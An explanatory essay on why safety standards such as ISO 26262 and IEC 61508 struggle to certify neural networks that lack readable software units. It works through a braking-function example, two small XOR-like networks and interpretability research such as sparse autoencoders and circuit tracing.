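# Why safety-related systems without a readable software unit level are hard to certify, and when conventional software is preferred

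## What is a software unit, and how do safety assessors use it?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a car that accelerates by itself or an infusion pump that delivers ten times the prescribed dose. A system is safety-related if its failure could contribute to injury or death. Its maker has to show, often to an independent assessor, that the product's remaining risk is acceptable. For software, much of the evidence concerns software units, the smallest parts of a design that engineers can specify and test on their own. The learned part of a neural network does not divide into such units, so systems that depend on a neural network are hard to certify. This is a reason to prefer conventional software, wherever it can do the job, because people wrote its behaviour as instructions.

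Each industry has its own standard for this work. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508 for industry in general, and ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018) adapts it to road vehicles. Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) checks whether each requirement in that part still applies to a trained model, and is the most systematic statement of the problem for cars.

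### From hazard to requirement

Work under ISO 26262 begins with a list of hazards. The standard defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour", where harm means physical injury or damage to people's health (quoted in Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). For a self-driving car, one hazard is failing to brake for an obstacle ahead. The team sets a safety goal for each hazard, which is a requirement for the whole vehicle. In this example, the goal might be that the car must brake in time to avoid obstacles in its path.

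The word "malfunctioning" does not cover performance limits. A camera system can work as its designers intended and still miss a pale lorry against a pale sky. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) lists such limits among the things ISO 26262 cannot account for. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers them.

The team then rates the risk of each hazard. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) lists three factors: how likely people are to be exposed to the situation, how well a driver could control it, and how severe the outcome could be. These determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). Anything below A needs only ordinary quality management. Cars meet obstacles on almost every journey, nobody in a self-driving car is ready to brake instead, and a collision at speed can kill,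 so the example belongs at ASIL D.

The hazard's level also applies to the safety goal and to every safety requirement that engineers derive from that goal, and it determines how rigorous their development must be. For each ASIL, the standard marks a method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither. In the error-handling table that Salay and colleagues reproduce, independent redundancy (for instance, two differently written programs running in parallel) has no recommendation at ASIL A or B, is recommended at C, and is highly recommended at D.

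Engineers use the V-model, drawn as a letter V, to describe the process that leads from a safety goal to a finished program. Down the left arm, they refine the goal into functional requirements, technical requirements, software requirements, a software architecture and finally the design of each unit, checking each new document against the one before it. Programmers write the code at the bottom. Up the right arm, testers try out single units, then the units joined together, then the complete software against its safety requirements. The unit level is the lowest stage of the V, where people design, write, review and test the units.

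### The unit

ISO 26262 defines a software unit as an "atomic level software component" of the architecture that allows "stand-alone testing", as quoted in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021). In practice, the developer decides what counts as atomic. Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, a unit is a software item that its maker does not subdivide. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, points out that this applies even if the item could be subdivided. It advises splitting the software until a developer can write each unit without making significant design decisions.

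That freedom has limits. ISO 26262 restricts the size of components and requires them to be cohesive, which roughly means that everything in a component should serve one purpose. Salay and colleagues read these rules as a guard against an architecture made of one enormous component. According to the Johner Institute, IEC 62304 also doesn't allow a maker to describe the units entirely in retrospect.

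The IEC 61508 counterpart of a software unit is the software module. A draft by IEC (1997) includes a table of techniques for "software module testing and integration". DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, relies on low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write source code from them without further information.

Much of Part 6 of ISO 26262 applies at the unit level. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in it, and 34 of them concern the design, verification or testing of units. By the 2017 count, about 40 per cent of those 34 do not apply to a trained model.

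### One requirement from start to finish

Suppose the architects of the self-driving car have given one unit this requirement: brake if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. Before anyone can write code, the requirement needs a formula. A car at speed *v* covers a distance *v* × *t* during the *t* seconds before its brakes take hold, and then a further *v*² ÷ 2*a* while it slows at a steady deceleration *a*:

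stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

Let *t* be 0.5 seconds and *a* be 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on dry asphalt. A car at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour, then needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres. With these numbers fixed, and a rule for impossible readings, the requirement gives exactly one right answer for every speed and distance. Engineers call such a specification complete. The code is short:

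```
function brake_decision(distance, speed):   # metres, metres per second
    if distance < 0 or speed < 0:
        decision = FAULT
    else:
        stopping = speed * 0.5 + speed * speed / (2 * 8.0)
        if distance < stopping:
            decision = BRAKE
        else:
            decision = NO_BRAKE
    return decision
```

A colleague who did not write the function now reads it line by line. ISO 26262 lists walk-throughs and inspections among its verification methods, and its design principles include a single exit point for each function, which is why the code has only one return statement. The reviewer can see that the comparison points the right way, and also needs to check the measurement units. If the speed sensor delivers kilometres per hour, the function will treat 72 as metres per second and calculate a stopping distance of 360 metres, and the car will brake for objects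 far down the road.

The reviewer may also object to the assumed deceleration of 8. On a wet road it may be nearer 5, which makes the stopping distance 50 metres, so the function would brake 15 metres too late. No test derived from the requirement would reveal this, because the mistake is in the requirement itself. A reviewer can find it only by knowing how wet roads affect braking and being able to read the line that contains the 8.

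Next, a tester runs the unit alone, without car, camera or brakes, on inputs with known right answers. One of the standard's methods is to choose inputs at the boundaries. At 20 metres per second, an obstacle at 34.9 metres must give BRAKE and an obstacle at 35.0 metres must give NO_BRAKE. A wrong answer would be serious at any ASIL. According to Salay and Czarnecki, a very low rate of random hardware failures is acceptable because nobody can eliminate them, but developers can eliminate every software error on an input they already know about.

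Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. ISO defines branch coverage as the percentage of branches in a program's control flow that run during a test, and every if-statement has two branches, one for true and one for false. The braking function has two if-statements and so four branches. The tests at 34.9 and 35.0 metres run three of them, or 75 per cent, since neither triggers FAULT. A third test with a distance of −1 raises coverage to 100 per cent. The standard also lists a stricter metric, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each half of the "or" can change the outcome by itself. That takes a fourth test, with a valid distance and a speed of −1. Low coverage usually means that tests are missing, but it can also reveal code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

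What remains is to tie the pieces together. Traceability is a recorded link from each hazard through requirements and design to code and tests. For the braking function the record might look like this, leaving out the functional and technical requirements in between:

| Item | Content | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard H1 | The car fails to brake for an obstacle ahead (ASIL D) | |
| Safety goal G1 | The car shall brake in time to avoid obstacles in its path | H1 |
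| Software requirement R1 | Brake if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance | G1 |
| Unit U1 | `brake_decision` | R1 |
| Tests T1 to T4 | 34.9 m; 35.0 m; distance −1; speed −1 | U1, R1 |

Engineers use the record in both directions. If T1 fails, they can look up which hazard is open again. If somebody changes the 8 to a 5, they know which tests to revise and repeat.

### What the assessor does with the evidence

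The developers gather all this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Salay and Czarnecki, it contains the hazards, the safety goals, the path from those goals to the detailed requirements, the results of verification and testing, and an argument that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough.

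Assessors work largely from such records. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, lists review reports on software units among the documents that matter in an ISO 26262 assessment. For medical devices, under IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an assessor establishes compliance by inspecting the required documentation and assessing the processes behind it. According to the Johner Institute, companies regularly have trouble in audits because their programmers wrote plenty of unit tests for individual classes and functions but never tested the units named in the architecture. Those tests may be good, but they do not connect to anything in the safety argument.

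The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) is a guide for assessors that breaks the software part of IEC 61508 into single requirements and lists the evidence they must check for each. It also reprints the standard's informal scale of rigour. The lowest grade is evidence with few or no objective acceptance criteria, such as field trials, or black-box tests (which cover only inputs and outputs) that rely on the tester's judgement. The middle grade has objective criteria, such as a coverage figure. The top grade is systematic reasoning that the software has the required property, as in a formal proof.

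IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. The lowest grade of rigour is enough for SIL 1 and 2. The standard recommends the middle grade, where available, for SIL 3 and the highest available grade for SIL 4. The assessor's independence from the developers also increases, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4.

On that scale, a successful road trial ranks below a coverage report on ten lines of code. An assumption behind the whole process helps explain this ranking. It holds that if developers work with adequate rigour, the remaining risk of a hazard from software failure falls to an acceptable level. Salay and Czarnecki call this the safety assurance principle. It concerns how people built the software much more than the software's measured error rate. Salay and Czarnecki offer it as a summary of how ISO 26262 works and give no data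 to show that the methods for a given ASIL reduce risk by a given amount. The principle is plausible because of cases like the braking function, where each step had a fair chance of catching a particular kind of mistake, although at least the review step worked only because somebody could read the code.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Borg and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a state-of-the-art network might have hundreds of millions of them. The input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, goes into a first layer of simple elements. Each element multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same with those results, and the last layer produces the answer, such as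 the probability that the image contains a pedestrian. No engineer chooses the weights. They typically start out random, and a training program runs the network on many examples with known answers, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. The finished network still needs an ordinary program to run it, mostly loops that multiply and add, and engineers can review and test that program like any other. Checking it automatically is harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code and found that they often returned incorrect results and could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Even a flawless check of the loops would not establish most of what the network does, because the same loops can detect pedestrians or sort parcels,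 depending on which weights they load. Salay and colleagues call the layers a "generic execution layer" because the training implements the function.

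## Why can a neural network's behaviour not be assigned to a readable unit?

The claim that a neural network has no software units can mean two things. In some systems, one network does all the work between the sensors and the controls, and nobody has divided that work into units that can be specified or tested. In other systems, a network does a single job among programmed components, such as finding the obstacles whose distance the `brake_decision` function needs. Engineers can treat that network as a unit because they can set a requirement and run tests at its boundary, but they cannot read what is inside it.

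A company whose system is one large network can restore a unit level by redesigning the system as several smaller components, some of them programmed. But the remaining networks would still be unreadable, because each consists of unlabelled weights.

### Systems that consist of a single network

ISO 26262 describes a software architecture as a hierarchy of interacting components. According to Salay and colleagues, this division matters for safety because assessors can understand a complex system piece by piece, and engineers can prove properties of the pieces and combine the proofs. An end-to-end system, in which one trained model maps sensor input directly to control output, has no designed pieces, so they conclude that its unit level "no longer exists".

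Their example is a network that Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues described in 2016, in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. It turned raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and some companies have since used this approach on public roads. A more traditional self-driving car has separate components for finding the lane and planning a path. If that car drifts onto the verge, investigators can check whether the lane detector put the line in the wrong place or the planner chose a bad path. Bojarski's network produces no separate lane position or path to check. Borg and colleagues describe a tool, also built by Bojarski and colleagues, that shows which parts of a camera image affected the network's decision. An investigator might learn from it that a shadow influenced the steering, but not whether the network mistook the shadow for a lane marking or for an obstacle.

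Salay and colleagues add a practical objection from a 2016 paper by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua. In some cases, an end-to-end system needs exponentially more training examples than a system with a programmed architecture. Each increase in problem size then multiplies the number of examples needed, so a task slightly harder than a feasible one may be infeasible. The result gives little indication of whether a particular driving task is one of these cases.

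Salay and colleagues conclude from this, in the body of their paper, that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end systems. In the summary they go further and recommend that the standard allow machine learning only at the level of components. They justify both recommendations by arguing that end-to-end systems don't fit the standard's assumptions. They do not show that such systems crash more often, and an argument about fit could not show that.

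Under the standard's rules on size and cohesion, a maker cannot answer the objection by calling the whole network one component. However, these rules are hard to apply to a network, because an assessor can count its weights but cannot easily tell how many jobs they do. In an oversized conventional program, the assessor can read the code and see that it does, for example, five unrelated jobs.

### Networks inside a programmed system

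Engineers have disagreed about how to classify a network that is only one part of a system. Borg and colleagues ran six workshops with Swedish companies, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo, on using neural networks to detect objects around a vehicle. The workshops did not settle whether ISO 26262 should treat a network as a single software unit or as a component.

Classifying a neural network as either a component or a unit causes problems. A component can contain several units, so if the network is a component, its developers should be able to name its units. If it is a unit, the standard's rules for units apply, including the rule that somebody inspects the implementation. Borg and colleagues assume in their discussion that the network is a unit, as do Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) in a follow-up study, *Automotive safety and machine learning*. Neither paper argues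 for this assumption, which is convenient because the developer decides what counts as atomic.

Four things in or around a network could count as the unit. In the table below, a neuron is one of the simple elements that make up a network's layers.

| Candidate | Can testers run it alone? | Can engineers give it a safety requirement? | Can reviewers see why it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program that runs the network | Yes | Only a general one: calculate correctly | Yes |
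| A neuron | Yes | Not usually | They can read the formula but not its purpose |
| A layer | Yes | Not usually | They can read the formulas but not their purpose |
| The whole network | Yes | Yes, at least in part | No |

The program comes closest to a conventional unit. The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It compares a network without its weights to a software library or a compiler, which contains little information about the application's purpose. Existing standards can cover this part. The information about the purpose is often in the weights, which for complex models such as neural networks may be too complex for people to understand and verify. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) points out that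 training changes only values in memory, not the code.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects to this way of dividing up a system. The wording of TR 5469 that Ladkin quotes, which differs from the published one, describes an ordinary algorithm that consults a trained model, much as a program might query a database. This description does not fit the adaptive flight controls that NASA tested on a modified F-15 fighter, where a neural network was part of the control loop and its output helped move the aircraft's control surfaces. The criticism of the diagram is fair, but it concerns the network's place in the wider system, and the code that multiplies and adds is still just as open to review.

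A neuron meets the part of the definition that requires stand-alone testing, because a tester can feed it numbers and check the sum. But it is hard to know what the sum should be for the car to behave correctly, since no requirement mentions the neuron. Aravantinos and Diehl wrote in 2018 that it was impossible, "at least as of today", to interpret the role of one particular neuron, a claim that later interpretability research has tested. Neurons can still be useful units for assessing the robustness of a complete network. Borg and colleagues cite work by El Mhamdi and colleagues that does this by treating single neurons as the components that fail. The calculation requires knowing how much a failed neuron could degrade the output, but not what the neuron is for.

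Layers are slightly better candidates for a readable unit, because engineers choose how many there are and how to connect them, and record this in a design document. TR 5469 suggests adapting the IEC 61508 limit on software module size by limiting the number of neurons, connections or layers instead of lines of code. This would keep a network small, which probably makes it easier to analyse, but it would not define what each layer does.

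The whole network is the best candidate for a unit. A worked example in TR 5469 is a warehouse robot that carries materials and must stop before it hits anything. A network turns camera images into a depth image, in which each point has a distance instead of a colour. An ordinary program turns the depth image into a three-dimensional view and checks it for safety violations, and if it finds one, the motor receives a stop signal. Only the network and its depth image fall outside existing standards. Engineers can write a requirement for the depth image, for instance that each distance must be correct to within five centimetres, and check the network's distances with a tape measure, without the rest of the robot. TR 5469 also lists interface, performance and black-box tests as applicable to such components.

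The depth network can therefore be a software unit by the definition in ISO 26262, but a reviewer can't read its assumptions as they could in `brake_decision`. There, the reviewer could object to the 8 because it was in a single line and meant a deceleration on dry asphalt. If all the network's training images came from warehouses with matt floors, it may give wrong distances on a polished floor that reflects the shelves. The assumption that floors are matt is somewhere in the weights, and a reviewer who doesn't already suspect it won't find it by reading them.

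### Two networks that meet the same requirement

A network small enough to check by hand shows why testing at the boundary cannot make up for this. Many emergency stop buttons have two redundant channels, so that a fault in one of them becomes visible as a disagreement. Let the requirement be: output 1 when the two on/off channels disagree, and 0 when they agree. Write 1 for on and 0 for off, and call the channels x1 and x2. Here are two networks with two neurons each, h1 and h2, and an output y:

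```
Network A                        Network B
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)             h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)         h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2                   y  = h1 + h2
```

The expression max(0, …) replaces a negative sum with zero. On the four possible on/off inputs, both networks are right every time:

| x1 | x2 | Required output | Network A: h1, h2, y | Network B: h1, h2, y |
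|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, **0** | 0, 0, **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, **1** | 0, 1, **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, **1** | 1, 0, **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 1, **0** | 0, 0, **0** |

"Disagree" has two clauses: channel 1 is on and channel 2 is off, or channel 1 is off and channel 2 is on. In network B, h1 responds to the first clause and h2 to the second, so an engineer could list one neuron per clause in a traceability record. If h1 failed and always output zero, the network would miss the first kind of disagreement but still detect the second.

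In Network A, by contrast, h1 counts the channels that are on, and h2 responds only when both are on. The output is the count, minus two if both are on. Neither neuron detects a disagreement. If h1 failed, the network would miss both kinds of disagreement, and with both channels on it would output −2, which has no meaning. An engineer writing the traceability record would have to link both neurons to both clauses, and the record would not help locate a fault.

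Network A is readable in a sense, because it has only two neurons and anybody can work out how it does its job. But its parts don't match the parts of the requirement. According to clause 9.2.3 of TR 5469, conventional software usually has some match of this kind, and testing depends on it. Testers design some tests from the structure of the problem and others from the structure of the program, and the two kinds of test support each other. Most technology that learns from data lacks this match.

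Both networks give the same results in all four tests, so the tests cannot show which one is in use. The networks can give different outputs when an input is neither on nor off. Suppose a damaged power supply makes both channels deliver 0.5. Network B subtracts one channel from the other and outputs 0, which means the channels agree. In network A, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the output is 1 and the machine reports a disagreement. Network A uses only the sum of the channels, so it cannot distinguish 0.5 and 0.5 from 1 and 0.

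More testing might not expose the difference either. If a tester holds one channel at 0 or 1 and moves the other through every value from 0 to 1, the two networks always give the same output. With x1 at 1 and x2 at 0.3, for example, both output 0.7. Their outputs differ whenever both channels are strictly between 0 and 1. If the channels sum to at most 1, network A's output is higher by twice the smaller channel. Otherwise, it is higher by twice the difference between 1 and the larger channel.

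If the channels in this example can only be on or off, the four tests cover every permitted input, and an assessor could accept either network without looking inside it. But there are far too many possible camera images to test them all, and a network's outputs for untested images depend on internal structure that the tests do not determine.

Programs can have the same defect. A programmer could meet the requirement with `x1 != x2` or with `x1 + x2 == 1`. Both pass all four tests, but the second fails at 0.5, as network A does. A reviewer who reads `x1 + x2 == 1` may well ask what happens when the inputs aren't whole numbers, but a large network with the same flaw has no line of code that would prompt a reviewer to ask this.

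### What happens when the network is trained again

Salay and colleagues argue that even if researchers found parts with clear functions in a finished network, as in network B, those parts would not be the missing units. Such structure emerges during training, they say, and "can change arbitrarily" if developers train the network again on slightly different data.

Their reasoning starts from the point where training stops, when no small change to the weights reduces the error any further. A large network has many such points. Networks at two of them can differ greatly in structure but behave alike, and training again on the same data can end at a different one. Networks A and B are a small example. Both have zero error on the four on/off examples, so that error gives no reason to prefer B. According to Salay and colleagues, developers therefore have difficulty finding the cause of a wrong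 answer and cannot easily reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

Some structural differences between networks are only differences in naming. Swapping h1 and h2 in network B changes the list of weights, but the network is the same in every useful sense, and an engineer could correct the traceability record by exchanging the two names. But no renaming turns network A into network B, and the argument depends on such deeper differences being common in large networks. Salay and colleagues offer no experiment on this, but it could be tested by training networks repeatedly and checking whether the same internal features reappear.

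The objection that a network's structure only emerges is weaker than it looks, because a unit may not have to exist in the design before anyone builds it. Aravantinos and Diehl note that DO-178C, the aircraft guidance, does not prescribe the order in which developers produce requirements, code and the links between them. Only the final state has to be coherent. An anonymous reviewer, whose comments they print with their paper, says the same is true of ISO 26262. Under those two documents, a company could in principle train a network, discover its parts and then write the unit descriptions. IEC 62304, which covers medical devices, is stricter if the Johner Institute is right that manufacturers are not allowed to describe the units entirely in retrospect.

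That leaves instability as the stronger part of the case, and a maker can address it by keeping the network's weights unchanged after the assessment, which fixes its structure. Rudolph, Voget and Mottok (2018) take this approach in *A consistent safety case argumentation for artificial intelligence*. They hold that the automotive standards of the time ruled out AI in safety-critical uses, and they construct a model of an AI system and a safety argument for it. The argument covers only deterministic networks that have finished learning before they go into the car, and it leaves all others to future research. Similarly, the classification table in TR 5469 provides only for learning during development wherever an AI component can affect a safety function. Learning in operation is possible only for components that other measures keep well apart from the safety function.

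Fixing the weights postpones the problem until the first update. Developers who change `brake_decision` can use the traceability record to find which tests to repeat. But retraining the network may make the entire description of its internal parts out of date, and the developers would have to find those parts again before they could say which evidence still holds.

### Why one correction can disturb another

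Clause 9.2.2 of TR 5469, "Non-separability of particular system behaviour", deals with a related difficulty. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) cites it for the general claim that one behaviour of an AI system cannot be separated from the rest. The clause itself is narrower and concerns mitigations, the measures that developers take against particular risks.

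In conventional software, developers link each risk to one or more mitigations and usually design these so that they do not interfere. For example, the FAULT branch in `brake_decision` mitigates the risk of impossible sensor readings. A tester can check it alone, and a reviewer can see that it has no effect on valid readings. For a network, the mitigation may be a batch of training images. Suppose a pedestrian detector often misses people in wheelchairs, and the developers add 5,000 pictures of wheelchair users and train it again. According to the clause, nobody can be certain how such data influence the trained network, or test that influence separately for each risk. The new images also affect the existing mitigations.

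Suppose, for example, that the owners of Network A decide that the right answer at (0.5, 0.5) is 0. The network's two neurons give the values 1 and 0 for that input, and the same values for (1, 0), where the answer must stay 1. Because the final step receives the same values in both cases, no change to that step can correct one answer and preserve the other. The correction has to change the weights of h1 or h2, which also help to produce the answers that were already right, whereas a program would need only one extra if-statement.

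The clause somewhat overstates the case when it rules out separate testing. The developers of the pedestrian detector can measure how often it finds wheelchair users before and after the change, and they can test it again on cyclists and children. But they cannot justify skipping any of these tests, because no part of the network is used only to detect wheelchair users, so each risk on the list adds to the testing they must do.

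TR 5469 is only guidance, but Ladkin points out that courts treat such documents as evidence of how the profession views its own practice. A maker who ignored the clause might therefore have to explain why after an accident.

### What could take the place of code and detailed requirements

One response is to build structure into a network instead of looking for it afterwards. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) proposes dividing networks into modules and making them use concepts that people recognise. In the two-channel example, this would mean requiring network B from the start. This approach works if the engineers already know which intermediate concepts the task needs.

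Aravantinos and Diehl doubt that the tasks given to neural networks can usually be broken down into low-level requirements. They argue that if engineers could do this, they could also program each piece by hand and would not need a network. Companies use networks for tasks where every attempt at programming by hand has done worse, above all in computer vision. On this view, the units are missing more because of the task than because of the neural network. The argument goes a little too far, since a team might well name useful stages, such as finding the wheels before deciding that something is a car, without being able to program any of them.

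They then go through the documents that aircraft software needs and look for the nearest equivalent in the development of a network:

| Conventional software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | The same |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | The network's architecture as it runs in the product, and its weights |
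| High-level tests | Validation and test data, on which nobody expects a perfect score |
| Low-level tests | None |

Aravantinos and Diehl use the term "learning configuration" for every setting that influences training other than the data and the architecture, down to the random starting numbers and the versions of the software and hardware. Together, the data, architecture and learning configuration should determine the finished network uniquely. This is a clever reading of DO-178C, since good low-level requirements give a programmer all the information needed to write the code, and these three give the training program all the information needed to produce the network. But reviewers also check code against low-level requirements, and no reviewer can compare a million pictures with a million weights and see whether they match. Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that code generators raise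 a similar worry, but people can at least inspect the code that a conventional generator produces.

So they propose to trace the data and the engineers' decisions instead. To connect the requirements to the data, they suggest a new document, the domain coverage model, which divides the intended surroundings into parts. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in towns, the model might list one-way streets, roundabouts and so on, and developers would link every picture to one of these. A part with hardly any pictures would reveal a gap. To account for the weights, which developers arrive at by trial and error, each version of the network should be linked to the previous one and to a measurement showing that it is better. The measurement should reflect what matters for safety. For example, mistaking a car for a pedestrian might be acceptable, but not the reverse.

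Henriksson and colleagues reached a similar position after interviewing two experts on automotive safety. They recommend setting requirements for the network's training and architecture design, and no longer trying to understand the connections inside it. Two interviews, of 48 and 30 minutes, are weak evidence, and they present the study as a first step.

Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that developers could get around their proposal by handing over only the last version and claiming to have found it at the first attempt. They consider requiring developers to start from a catalogue of approved simple networks and add one layer at a time, but concede that this may be too restrictive, since some networks improve only after several layers are added.

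SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected their paper in 2019. One reviewer found the ideas too rough. A second praised the tracing of successive versions as an excellent combination of design and testing traceability, but objected that linking requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The link records why each picture is in the training set. For `brake_decision`, a code reviewer could also trace the requirement to the line of code that implements it.

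## Can interpretability research find units inside a trained network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks work on the inside. If its researchers could find parts with a readable purpose, a maker could describe those parts after training and treat them as software units. They have found some, but a unit needs more than a readable purpose. The `brake_decision` function has four properties that a part of a network would also need:

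1. An engineer can state its function: brake if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance.
2. A tester can run it alone, without the car.
3. It leaves no large remainder. Once a reviewer has read the ten or so lines, no other code in the unit can affect the answer.
4. It survives changes elsewhere. If developers rewrite the lane detector, `brake_decision` and its tests stay as they were. The equivalent for a network is that the part still exists after retraining.

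Even if a maker freezes the weights, the unit descriptions will depend on who analysed the network unless different teams find the same parts.

### Why single neurons do not qualify

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them. This is called superposition.

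Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three things. It could output (1, 0) for a cyclist, (0, 1) for a traffic cone and (1, 1) for a puddle. One neuron responds to cyclists and puddles and the other to cones and puddles, so an engineer could not trace either neuron to a single requirement. The arrangement works as long as the three rarely appear together. But a cyclist next to a cone also gives (1, 1), and the rest of the network will treat the pair as a puddle.

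### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers call the entries in this list features. For the two neurons above, n1 and n2, it could be:

```
cyclist = max(0, n1 - n2)
cone    = max(0, n2 - n1)
puddle  = max(0, n1 + n2 - 1)
```

Each of the three things now activates exactly one feature. Adding features recovers the original values, since n1 is cyclist plus puddle and n2 is cone plus puddle. In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. Researchers record a layer's activity on a large number of inputs and train the autoencoder to rebuild that activity from a list with only a few non-zero entries. They then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

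Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether this procedure gives the same list twice. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both saw the same text in the same order, and only their random starting values differed. They paired the features for the best overall match and counted a pair as shared if the two were similar enough, both in what activated them and in what they contributed to the reconstruction. By this measure, 42 per cent were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

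Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature's label predicted well when it would be active. The closest match in the other autoencoder responded to single characters inside longer words.

Longer training increased the overlap, and so did an older type of autoencoder. Earlier studies that used this type with fewer features on another small model, GPT-2, had found more than 90 per cent of features in common. But adding features reduced the overlap, and a complete description of a large network would probably require more of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a layer's activity but should not be treated as a list of what the model truly uses. Freezing the weights is therefore not enough for certification, because two assessors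 could analyse the same frozen network and write different traceability records, both with sensible entries.

### Features in driving models

Most of this research concerns language models, but two research teams applied sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving in 2026. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner that receives one camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). The planner proposes several paths and picks the one with the best score. The researchers trained autoencoders on the planner's internal summary of the situation and grouped features that tended to be active together. This produced four groups: left turns, right turns, slow or stopped driving straight ahead, and fast driving straight ahead. The most active group matched the route instruction in 98.3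 per cent of scenes.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the route instruction is one of the planner's inputs. The accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight driving, 92.9 for left turns and 86.4 for right turns. For these to average 98.3, between 78 and 89 per cent of the scenes must have been straight driving, and a program that always answered "straight" would have been right that often. Gagvani and colleagues also measured how much the features depended on the camera. The image accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation directly and another 18.5 per cent in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds came from the route instruction and the car's own motion.

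Their other experiments are more informative about readable parts. They edited images so that only one thing changed, such as the colour of a traffic light or the presence of a stop sign, and particular features responded consistently. When they turned single features up and down, the planner shifted its path sideways, curved it or braked by steadily increasing amounts. If one feature responded to red lights and also increased braking, an engineer could write its function into a requirement. However, the tester would be changing the feature inside the network and watching the rest of the planner react, which is closer to integration testing than to running a unit alone.

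In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) looked for features that influence an end-to-end model's separate scores for collision avoidance, traffic lights and progress. They set a feature to its average value and measured how much each score changed. They calculated how concentrated that influence was, from 0 for a feature that affects all scores equally to 1 for a feature that affects only one. This comes close to measuring the cohesion that ISO 26262 requires of components.

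Motzkus and Bernhard also suppressed features they had linked to driving errors. Without retraining, the models then did better at avoiding collisions, staying within the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. A manufacturer could use this method to correct a known fault quickly, but would have to repeat the tests for every other hazard, as it would after retraining.

### Circuit tracing

Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, developed circuit tracing to show how features lead to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. They train a network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to predict the outputs of the language model's main calculating layers from the inputs to those layers. Replacing the layers with this network produces a replacement model made of features that people can label. For one prompt, they add a correction wherever the replacement model is wrong,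 so that its output matches the original exactly. They then draw a graph of which features influenced which others, remove the unimportant ones, and test the graph by suppressing features in the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers from 0 to 99, which gives 10,000 possible sums. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and it fed into features for answers ending in 5. That is an exact function, almost a line of code. They had labelled the same feature "the sum ends in 5" when they had only examples of text, and they could correct the label because they could check every sum. The same check isn't possible for a network that detects pedestrians, because nobody can list every possible pedestrian.

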